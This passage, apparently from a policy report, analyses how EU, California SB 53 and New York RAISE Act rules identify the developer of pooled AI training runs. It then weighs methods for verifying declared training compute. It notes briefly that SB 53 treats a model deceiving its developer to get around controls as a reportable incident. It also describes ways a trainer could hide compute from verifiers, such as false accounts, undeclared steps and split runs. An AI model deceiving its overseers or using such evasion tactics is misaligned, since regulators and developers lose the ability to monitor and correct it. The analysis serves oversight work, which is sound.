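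Designation settles the model's status, but the duties fall on its provider, so if the Commission designated B's model, it would still have to show that B was the provider. Its case would be stronger if it designated A's model, which it can do below 10^25, because A is plainly the provider of what it released. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of larger modifications. This implies that A should consider smaller ones, such as B's, in its own risk assessment. But A's duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision, and B might have finished by then.

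All of this depends on the Commission noticing the model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models. The Commission may be more likely to learn about a pooled run through these channels than through the unit's own monitoring.

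### Enforcement since August 2026

The enforcement steps reported so far have not tested who counts as the provider of a pooled model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with it. None of these requests is publicly known to concern a pooled run. A recipient can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the underlying rules, so a coordinator that receives a request should mark which parts of its compute total are estimates.

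The European Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make this necessary. As of May 2026, its page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) had only the July 2025 version. There is also no sign of a delegated act changing the threshold.

The Commission's draft procedural rules would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*). A pooled project may break up long before that period ends, so its coordinator should decide in advance who will keep the records and answer the AI Office's letters.

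## Identifying the developer under California and New York law

California imposes its duties on whoever trains a frontier model, while the EU imposes them on whoever places one on the market. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's law-firm alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). No known pooled training run has come close to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

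Suppose 200 contributors each perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a project whose coordinator owns no chips. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the 10^26 threshold, so the result is a frontier model, but no participant supplied more than 0.6% of the threshold. Whether the model has a frontier developer depends on how the definition is worded.

### Two conditions for a frontier developer

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The model must also be one "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power. This computing power condition applies both to people who trained a model and to people who only initiated the training.

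The coordinator of the invented run easily meets the first condition. "Trained" could describe either the contributors, whose machines did the arithmetic, or the coordinator, who directed those machines. "Initiated" fits the coordinator much better. SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Someone can initiate training without performing it, so the newer wording suits a coordinator without chips.

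The words about initiating and intending also make the duties apply earlier. On its own, the definition of a frontier model covers only a model whose training has already passed 10^26 operations. With those words, a coordinator whose token target implies 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is covered from the first day of training if it meets the second condition. A coordinator who starts an open-ended run and expects to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP is not covered unless its planned or actual total passes 10^26.

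The second condition is the difficult one, because it concerns what "the person" used. The Legislature probably added it with fine-tuning in mind. Without it, a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned an open model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have "trained" a frontier model and would have to give the state a transparency report. The act's findings don't mention shared hardware, so there is little reason to think lawmakers considered pooled runs.

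SB 53 doesn't define "person", "use" or "train". It does define an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by or shares a controller with another person. This implies that organisations can be persons, but it doesn't settle whether a loose group can be one.

### Who used the computing power

No court appears to have interpreted these words, and there are three plausible readings.

**The coordinator used everyone's compute.** A developer can use computing power without owning it. AI companies often train on chips rented from cloud companies, and it would be strange to conclude that the cloud company used the computing power and the AI company did not. The same reasoning presumably applies to borrowed chips. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a developer could defeat those purposes if spreading ownership of the chips were enough to escape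 the law.

This reading is weakest on control, because a company that rents chips decides what they compute, while a contributor to an open-entry run can leave at any time and may run its own version of the training software. A coordinator could also argue that it used only the updates it accepted. If validators rejected a quarter of the work in the hypothetical run, the coordinator would by that count have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and would fall below the threshold, even if the model's total included the rejected work.

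**The group may be one person.** If the contributors have formed a company or an association, that body is a person in any ordinary sense, and it used the whole 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It is much less certain that 200 strangers running the same software are one person. Even if they are, SB 53 has no rule for deciding which of them must publish the report.

The history of the California bills could affect this reading. If the Legislature removed words from an earlier draft that expressly covered groups acting in concert, a court could infer that legislators meant to exclude such groups. The committee's analysis of SB 1047 summarises the bill's main definitions and doesn't include one for "person". But a summary could easily have left out a routine definition, so a lawyer arguing the point should check the full text of each draft.

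**Nobody qualifies.** On the narrowest reading, each person used only the output of their own machines, so nobody in the hypothetical run reached 10^26. The wording gives this reading some support, since the Legislature could have ended the definition after "a frontier model" but added a separate condition about the person's own use. But if only a person's own machines counted, a company that rented every chip wouldn't qualify either, which can't be right. Anyone defending the narrow reading therefore has to explain why renting counts as use and borrowing does not.

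The readings give these answers for the three kinds of pooled run:

| Kind of run | Coordinator used everyone's compute | Group is one person | Each person used only their own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-contributor | The coordinator | The consortium, if the contributors have formed one | Nobody |
| Open-entry | The coordinator, with more room for dispute | The project team and contributors together, which is doubtful in California | Nobody |
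| Coordinator-free | Nobody | All participants together, which is very doubtful in California | Nobody |

For an approved-contributor run, the coordinator is very probably the frontier developer, because it agrees terms with each contributor and the arrangement looks a lot like renting compute. If several organisations direct the run jointly, their joint venture is the more natural candidate. In an open-entry run, the coordinator is still the most likely developer, particularly if it pays contributors, because the payment resembles rent.

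In the coordinator-free run, whoever started the first machine may have "initiated" the training, but that person didn't direct the other machines and can hardly have used their computing power, as the second condition requires. Such a model would probably have no frontier developer under California law.

A very large contributor could be a frontier developer alongside the coordinator, as the definition doesn't limit a model to one developer. If one company supplies 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP from its own data centres, it has arguably used the threshold amount by itself. The company would reply that it only supplied hardware, as a cloud company does. That argument is convincing if the company had no say in the training, but less so if it helped choose the data or the design.

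The second condition also leaves a gap when independent groups train a model one after another. Suppose one group trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues it with 9 × 10^25 more. California most likely counts the original run, so the finished model would have 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither group used 10^26. A court would have good reason to reject the argument that the second group inherits the first group's use along with its weights, because the same argument would make the fine-tuning hobbyist a frontier developer. The second group would clearly be a provider under the European one-third rule, since it doubled the original compute.

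### The revenue test

A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in gross revenue. The Legislature originally set the figure at $100 million and raised it during the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

Lending hardware does not make a contributor an affiliate, because affiliation depends on control. If a startup with $20 million in revenue coordinates a run using chips lent by a cloud company with $5 billion in revenue, the startup is still below the revenue threshold. If the cloud company controls the startup, their revenues are added together and exceed the threshold. This stops a large company from avoiding the test by putting its training run in a small subsidiary, but several large companies could still avoid it by backing a coordinator that none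 of them controls. SB 1047 would have told courts to disregard a corporate structure that affiliated companies had designed to avoid liability, but SB 53 has no such clause.

The test measures revenue, and a pooled run can be expensive without earning any. At the mid-2026 rents mentioned earlier, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $340 million. Investors or the contributors themselves could cover that, and the project could still have no revenue. SB 53 does not specify whether donations or newly issued blockchain tokens count as gross revenue, which could matter for a project funded by either.

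Treating the group as one person could make it a large frontier developer. If the 200 contributors include 50 companies with an average annual revenue of $12 million, those companies together earn $600 million a year. A regulator could argue that this total counts as the group's revenue, even though almost none of the money is related to the model. The companies would answer that a group's revenue is only what it earns as a group. The text supports either position, so a company should consider this question before it joins a run that might pass 10^26.

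### What a low-revenue collective would owe

The revenue test matters a great deal, because most of SB 53's demanding duties apply only above it:

| Rule in SB 53 | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
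| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Do not silence or punish whistleblowers, and tell the relevant employees their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
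| Give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Suppose the coordinator of the hypothetical run is a nonprofit with $2 million in revenue, and a court would treat it as the frontier developer. The coordinator must then publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases the model. The report must give the website's address, a way to contact the coordinator, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An ordinary model card with this information is enough, and the coordinator could write one in an afternoon.

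The report SB 53 requires doesn't have to state how much compute the model used. Unlike European law, SB 53 also doesn't require developers to notify the regulator when a model crosses the threshold. California could therefore receive a compliant report on a pooled model without learning its total training compute or how the coordinator calculated it.

Sharing the weights with contributors during training does not trigger the reporting duty, because SB 53 excludes making a model available to others mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. The exclusion does not cover publishing intermediate checkpoints for anyone to use. Once the run has passed 10^26, each public checkpoint may count as a new or substantially modified frontier model, so the coordinator would be wise to update its report each time.

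The nonprofit must also report critical safety incidents, a narrower category than the name suggests. A contributor's malicious update to the model could be an unauthorised modification of the weights, but the nonprofit must report it under that heading only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable. So is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

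The whistleblower rules would protect few people in a pooled run. They cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and according to the committee's analysis of SB 53, lawmakers removed contractors from these protections. Volunteers and independent validators are usually not employees either, so this part of the law would not protect them, even though a validator might be the person best placed to notice something dangerous in the updates.

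If the nonprofit ignored its duties, it would not face SB 53's civil penalties. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from a large frontier developer. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue a frontier developer of any size and recover attorney's fees. The state might also try to enforce the other duties, such as publishing the report, through more general California law.

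The Legislature chose this light treatment of small developers to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and its findings acknowledge that such companies may need further legislation. A collective that trains a model above 10^26 operations with almost no revenue doesn't match that description, because only its income is small.

### New York's definition of a person

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that largely replaced it (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The governor had objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment brought the act much closer to SB 53.

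| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Only developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers, with more for large ones |
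| Test for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | The same $100 million in compute spending | Revenue above $500 million |
| Meaning of "person" | Undefined | Includes a group acting in concert | Includes a group acting in concert |
| Research exemptions | None | Accredited colleges and universities, for academic research | Accredited New York colleges and universities, for academic research; the Empire AI consortium |
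| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a frontier developer, including the condition about the computing power the person has used. But it also defines "person", and that definition ends with any "group of persons acting in concert". Together, the two definitions mean that the 200 contributors could be one frontier developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. New York's text therefore supports treating the contributors as one developer, a reading that is very uncertain in California.

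The act does not define "acting in concert." The phrase fits contributors to a pooled run well, because they have a common goal, follow shared rules and know that others are training the same model. It is a poor fit for people who only rent out chips and don't know what the chips compute. The phrase could also cover the two groups that each train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP if they planned the handover together, but it would not if the second group just found the first group's weights online.

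A defendant in California might point out that New York's Legislature defined "person" and California's did not. This is weak evidence of what California intended, because New York lawmakers may have carried the definition over without thinking about pooled training. Their amendment kept it word for word from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the governor first signed.

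The amendment had its largest effect on expensive projects with little income. The original act valued compute at average cloud prices, so a group that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would probably have passed $100 million whatever its revenue, although volunteers could have argued that they had not "spent" anything. A group above $100 million would have owed the full set of duties and could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change from this compute-based test to California's revenue test. Under the amended act, the same group owes only the basic duties unless its revenue exceeds $500 million.

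The amended act applies to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York. A single contributor in Brooklyn could be enough for a model to count as partly developed in the state, and an open model will almost certainly run there after its release. A New York university that lends its cluster to the run for academic research is exempt, but the coordinator and the other contributors are not, and the operations its cluster performs still count towards the model's total.

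The definition of "person" also lists, as its last item, a *nongovernmental* organisation or group. It may therefore exclude public bodies, possibly including a consortium of national computing centres.

Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, name their significant owners and three contacts, and help pay the office's costs. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. As in California, the larger civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A low-revenue collective may therefore count as the developer under New York's law without the state having a way to fine it for missing a report.

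New York could fill such gaps without new legislation, because the office can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. The office could use these powers to explain when contributors act in concert, or to require developers to disclose their compute totals.

### Federal law and pre-emption

No federal law displaced either state's rules as of 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reviewed the debate in Congress. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but the order does not itself repeal them. SB 53 provides that it gives way where federal law pre-empts it. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and its original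 version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targeted. On 19 November, Trahan, one of the sponsors, announced a rewrite that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

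The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a definition of developer that fits pooled runs better than California's. It defines a frontier developer as an "entity" that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model using the threshold amount of computing power. It omits California's separate condition that the person itself used that amount. A coordinator that starts a run above 10^26 would therefore qualify regardless of whose compute it used. A run without a coordinator would remain difficult, since the bill doesn't define "entity" and a crowd of unconnected participants would be hard to call one.

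The bill would also make it harder for a well-funded project to stay in the lowest tier by earning little. Its test for a large frontier developer combines gross revenue above $50 million with at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Both figures cover the previous three years and include affiliates. The hypothetical nonprofit would fall below both, but a collective with modest income and a very large budget might not.

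## Checking a total that a project declares

A regulator who receives a compute total usually has to rely on the developer's report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK regimes in April and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm the reported figure.

The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* distinguishes two ways of breaking the reporting rules: declaring too little compute, and not declaring a model at all. A project that reports its compute, publishes its model and answers questions can break them only by declaring too little. A regulator can check such a project's total in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

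### Recomputing the total

Suppose a project declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion training tokens. Six times parameters times tokens gives the same figure, so the arithmetic is right. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but the weights don't record how many tokens it was trained on. If the project used 9 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, and neither check would reveal it.

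Recomputing the total therefore catches honest mistakes, such as using the wrong parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model. The regulator still has to confirm the token count some other way.

### Comparing it with the ledger and the checkpoints

An open-entry run can leave more public evidence of its token count than a company's run, because the work passes between strangers. Covenant-72B's contributors uploaded their updates to their own online storage and published the access details on the Bittensor blockchain, a public ledger. An outsider can use these records to count rounds and contributors. If the storage still holds the updates, an outsider with two successive checkpoints (saved copies of the shared model) could also repeat the averaging and confirm that the updates between them produced the later checkpoint.

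Multiplying the number of rounds by the accepted updates per round and the standard batch size gave 1.23 trillion tokens for Covenant-72B, close to the declared 1.1 trillion. The batch size is the least reliable of these factors, because an update has the same format whether the contributor trained on 12 million tokens or 100 million. Lidin and colleagues mention in their Covenant-72B report that some contributors had more than the expected eight B200s.

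Still, this could distort the total only to a limited extent. For the accepted work to reach 10^25 FLOP, the average contributor would have had to do about 19 times the standard amount in every 20-minute round. At the run's usual speed per chip, that would take about 150 B200s per contributor.

A cooperating project can reduce the remaining doubt by putting the regulator in touch with a sample of contributors, who can supply training logs or chip-rental invoices. They should send these directly to the regulator, because a log that passes through the coordinator adds little evidence beyond the coordinator's own statement.

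### Comparing the model's loss with its compute

*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how loss falls as developers use larger models, more data and more compute. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that a regulator could use them in reverse, measuring how well a model performs to infer how much compute went into it.

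Estimating compute from loss is difficult because loss changes slowly as compute grows. If loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. An error of 2% in the loss therefore becomes an error of about 50% in the estimated compute, and an error of 5% makes the estimate wrong by a factor of 2.7. Differences in data quality alone could easily cause errors of this size.

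The method also underestimates the compute used in pooled runs. By Epoch AI's formula, a model trained by 350 contributors with 10^25 FLOP performs like one trained centrally with 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator using a scaling law fitted to company runs would infer the smaller figure, and would not find a declared total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP suspicious.

The check is more useful when a model is much *better* than its declared compute predicts. The project may have left some compute out of its total, used unusually good data, or trained on the test questions. The JRC's experts suggest the method for spot checks on models that are clearly below the threshold, and I doubt it can do much more.

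### When the estimates disagree

The JRC's experts would treat hardware and architecture estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so a gap between two and ten is larger than honest error would explain but too small to count as evidence under this test. The coordinator in the earlier example, who announced 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 2 × 10^25, could fall in this range. Even if the contributors' hardware records gave the true figure, it would be only 2.5 times the announced one.

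A stricter rule makes more sense when the total is near a threshold. The project should then explain any gap that exceeds the 30% margin and could move the total across that threshold. In a pooled run, the likely causes of a gap are missing contributors, rejected updates, oversized batches and recomputed activations. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the inputs behind each estimate.

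The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* also proposes estimating compute from the energy used in training. This works better for a data centre with its own meter than for volunteers, whose electricity bills also cover the rest of their household's use.

The JRC's experts acknowledge that none of these comparisons can detect a provider who falsifies every figure consistently, because the figures come from the provider. To verify the total directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware, which in a pooled run could belong to dozens of owners.

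### Whether a contribution was useful

Validators in open-entry runs already check contributors' work, but different checks establish different facts, which limits how far a regulator can reuse them. A check may show that the work improved the model, that a machine did the computation correctly, how many operations the machine performed, or who owned the machine. Evidence of one is often not evidence of the others. For example, a contributor can correctly perform 10^18 operations on worthless data, or submit a helpful update copied from someone else.

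Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which mainly tests usefulness. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it worked in an earlier run that produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator takes a contributor's update $u$ and a small random sample of text $D$, and calculates

$$\text{score} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta + \beta u, D)$$

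Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the shared model, and $\beta$ scales the update down so that the validator tests only a small step. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could test only five contributors per round. It therefore ranked those five against one another and used the results to update a long-term rating for each, similar to a chess rating.

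Contributors can also see one another's updates, so someone could upload another person's work and earn a good score without training anything. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own portion of data for the round. The validator scores each update twice, once on the assigned data and once on random data. An honest contributor's update usually helps more on the assigned data, because the contributor has just trained on it. The validator records +1 when the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average. A copier's results tend to cancel out, so the average stays near zero.

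The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of contributors. It looks for late or malformed uploads, and for copies of the model that have drifted more than about three update steps from the validator's copy. Each failure multiplies the contributor's running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to less than a quarter. The final score is the running average times the long-term rating. The earlier run added only the updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors to the shared model, with equal weight. Covenant-72B raised the limit to 20.

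None of this measures operations. Contributors may change their training software and train on other data in addition to their assigned data. In a simulation, a contributor that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that processed the default 400,000, so the system rewards contributors for doing more than the ledger shows. Lidin and colleagues write that they could not measure how much data each contributor processed. They give the 1.2-billion-parameter model's total as 100 to 200 billion tokens, which works out to 7 × 10^20 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This twofold range is harmless for a model of that size, but it would matter a great deal for one near 10^25 FLOP.

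### Whether a computation was correct

Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks generated text, such as the answers that volunteers produce for reinforcement learning. A model produces a long list of internal values for every token. The contributor's software records the largest of these values at regular intervals and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the declared model over the finished text and compares its own values with the record, allowing small deviations because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently. In the experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms.

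*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports using TOPLOC with unvetted volunteers. Checking text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. Both take about the same number of operations, but a GPU can process all the tokens at once when checking, while it has to generate them one by one.

TOPLOC alone would not detect a contributor who generated answers with a small model and then ran the large model over them to create the records. The validators also checked whether the large model would plausibly have generated those words, and they rejected answers that stopped suspiciously early. The software assigned each machine its questions so that contributors could not pick the easy ones.

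Of the methods projects have used in live pooled runs, TOPLOC comes closest to counting operations. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters, so generating each token takes about 64 billion operations. Multiplying that by the number of tokens in verified answers gives a minimum for the compute spent on generation, since the project also generated answers that it discarded, for example because they came from an outdated version of the model. TOPLOC doesn't cover training steps, which trusted central machines performed in INTELLECT-2. A regulator would have to rely on Prime Intellect's own logs for those.

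Verde, from the company Gensyn, does cover training. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, have a client give the same job to two or more trainers and compare the results. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

1. Each trainer sends *hashes* of its checkpoints. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes.
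2. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which the trainers disagree. They repeat that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until the dispute is down to a single training step.
3. The trainers send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first one that differs.
4. The referee performs that one operation and rejects the trainer whose answer is wrong.

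The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. Honest trainers must get identical results down to the last bit, so Gensyn wrote software that forces all chips to add numbers in the same order. This made training a model with about a billion parameters around 60% slower.

The client fixes the model, the data and the number of steps, so a correct result also implies a known number of operations. At least two trainers have to do all of the training, but on the reading of the EU rules given earlier, the repeated work would not count towards the model's total. Verde would not work in a run like Covenant-72B's, where contributors may change their settings and two honest contributors can produce different updates.

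### Training records since 2021

An approach that needs less computation is to check small parts of the training against the trainer's records. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this idea for machine learning. The trainer saves checkpoints and notes which data it used between them, and a verifier repeats selected stretches to see whether the results match. The method relies on training being hard to run backwards, so that someone who has only the finished weights should find it difficult to invent a believable history for them. Arun and colleagues criticize the method, pointing out that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks.

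Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a plan for regulators based on such records. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors would sample chips and ask the developer for a transcript that explained each fingerprint. They could then check properties of the run, including its total training compute. Shavit saw that pooling would make this harder, because each owner would devote only a small share of its chips to the shared run, and an inspector who audited one owner could easily miss it. Shavit suggested sampling all owners as if they were one. The plan did not cover consumer graphics cards.

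Nobody has built that system. A follow-up from the same year, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), describes how a verifier can test whether the declared data was used in training. The test relies on models briefly remembering recent training data especially well. It is weaker at finding extra data that a trainer left out of the declaration, which is the more important failure when someone under-reports compute. In 2025, the JRC's experts wrote that the technology for Shavit's full plan was not available, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed proof-of-training methods as ideas without working prototypes.

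That rating is now partly out of date. *OVIG* (June 2026) describes a protocol in which a trainer commits to its record before anyone chooses which intervals to check. A committee then reruns those intervals, and the trainer gets paid only if all of them pass. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a working system and tested it in September on models with up to 2 billion parameters. Their software creates a signed chain of records, one for each training step, and each record contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. The software reruns about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. This slowed training of the 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

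If a trainer falsifies $k$ steps and the software repeats each step with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1%, the chance of catching at least one false step is 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300. Random repetition therefore works well against someone who slips bad data into many steps, the kind of attack Liu and Sharma tested. But hiding compute may need only one false step. A trainer could do a month of undeclared training and record the whole change as a single update, which random repetition would catch only 1% of the time. To counter this, a verifier could always repeat the steps in which the weights moved furthest, as some proof-of-learning schemes already do. The record also has to begin with untrained weights, or it will omit all the earlier training.

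Applying this to a pooled run looks affordable. Covenant-72B's accepted work consisted of about 105,000 contributor-rounds (one contributor training for one round). Repeating 1% of them would take a machine with eight B200s about 350 hours and cost roughly $17,000 at mid-2026 rental prices. The obstacle is missing information. Nobody can reproduce a contributor's update without the state of its optimiser and the changes it had not yet sent, both left over from earlier rounds. A future coordinator could require contributors to keep these for each round until a validator had drawn its sample.

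*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic in and out of a data centre, so that an operator can later show that its declared work accounts for it all. This method is less suited to a pooled run because there is no single building to monitor, and each contributor's site would need its own equipment.

Cryptographers can also produce mathematical proofs that a computation was correct. According to Arun and colleagues, producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind that takes less computing, but it certifies only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. Neither the computing needed for this proof nor its result depends on the number of training steps, so it cannot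 help anyone count operations.

| Method | Was the work useful? | Was the computation correct? | How many operations? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Yes, on a sample of text | Not tested | Not measured | An account |
| TOPLOC | Not tested | Yes, for generated text | A minimum for generation | Not shown |
| Verde | Not tested | Yes, if one trainer is honest | Yes, for a fixed job | Not shown |
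| Proof-of-learning | Not tested | Probably, but attacks exist | Yes, if the record is complete | Not shown |
| Training Witnesses | Not tested | Very probably, for recorded steps | Yes, if no step hides extra training | Not shown |

### One operator with many accounts

None of these methods identifies the person behind a machine. INTELLECT-2's ledger linked contributions to signed addresses, but an address is only an account, and one operator can open several.

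Suppose a round accepts 20 updates, each based on 12 million tokens, and one operator controls five of the accounts. The project reports 20 contributors when there were 16. The compute total doesn't change, because the model has the same number of parameters and the round used 240 million tokens regardless of who owned the machines.

The exception is an account with no training behind it. If an operator trains once and submits the same update from five accounts, a ledger that multiplies accounts by the standard batch will include 48 million tokens that nobody processed. This makes the declared total too high, so it would not hide a model that had crossed a threshold. Gauntlet's test on assigned data should catch most such copies, because each account has different data. Gauntlet also squares scores before calculating payments, so one strong update can earn more than ten weak ones, which gives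 operators a reason not to split up their machines.

The number of participants in Covenant-72B could be higher or lower than the 70 accounts that Lidin and colleagues counted. They call 70 a lower bound because accounts can change hands, but some participants may have held several accounts, which a count of accounts can't detect.

False identities matter more for the other two questions about a pooled run. Under California's law, a company that supplied over 10^26 operations through 50 accounts might be a frontier developer, even though the ledger would show 50 small contributors. False identities can also defeat verification, because Verde's guarantee requires at least one honest trainer and fails if one dishonest operator controls all the trainers assigned to a job.

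### Are open pooled runs easier to audit?

There is a good case that a total declared by a pooled project is easier to check than one declared by a company. An outsider checking a company's model may have only the company's statement, whereas anyone can download Covenant-72B's weights and intermediate checkpoints, look up its training data and read its ledger without asking permission. Dozens of outsiders also handled the model during training, so the developers would have found it hard to invent a whole month of the run or leave one out.

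Most of this advantage comes from openness rather than pooling, though. Marin, with its single operator and published logs, is easier to audit than any pooled run so far. A pooled project that kept its data and updates private would be harder to audit than an ordinary company, because a company has complete hardware records that a regulator can demand.

Even an open run has parts that the public cannot see, such as private training data. About a fifth of the text in the short final phase of Covenant-72B's pre-training, or nearly 3 billion tokens, was synthetic. If the developers had generated it privately with a model of similar size, the EU total would grow by about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or less than 0.1%. A project that relied heavily on private synthetic data could have used much more compute that the ledger would not show.

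Later training is probably the more serious gap. Covenant-72B was fine-tuned offline, so the ledger does not cover that stage, though fine-tuning added little to the total. Suppose a project's ledger supports a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the team then spends another 1.5 × 10^24 on private reinforcement learning. The finished model has used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the pooled stage would still pass every check. A regulator should ask for separate logs of everything done after the last public checkpoint and compare that checkpoint with the released model. A large improvement between the two would be a reason to ask how much training the team had done.

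Missing hardware records are the easiest gap to close. Covenant-72B's developers published the minimum hardware they expected, but not what each contributor used, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate compute from the hardware to check the estimate from the token count. When a machine joined INTELLECT-2, the project's software detected its GPU, memory and storage and sent the details to a central service. Contributors control their own machines and could falsify these entries, but even imperfect records would let a regulator make a second estimate without relying on the token count.

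## Detecting a run divided to stay under a threshold

A regulator can check a declared total, but some developers may declare nothing and divide the training work so that each part stays below a reporting threshold and nobody who sees one part has reason to ask about the rest. Researchers call this *compute structuring*, after the banking term for splitting a large cash deposit into small ones that the bank doesn't have to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) limits the term to work that a developer splits or modifies in order to avoid regulation.

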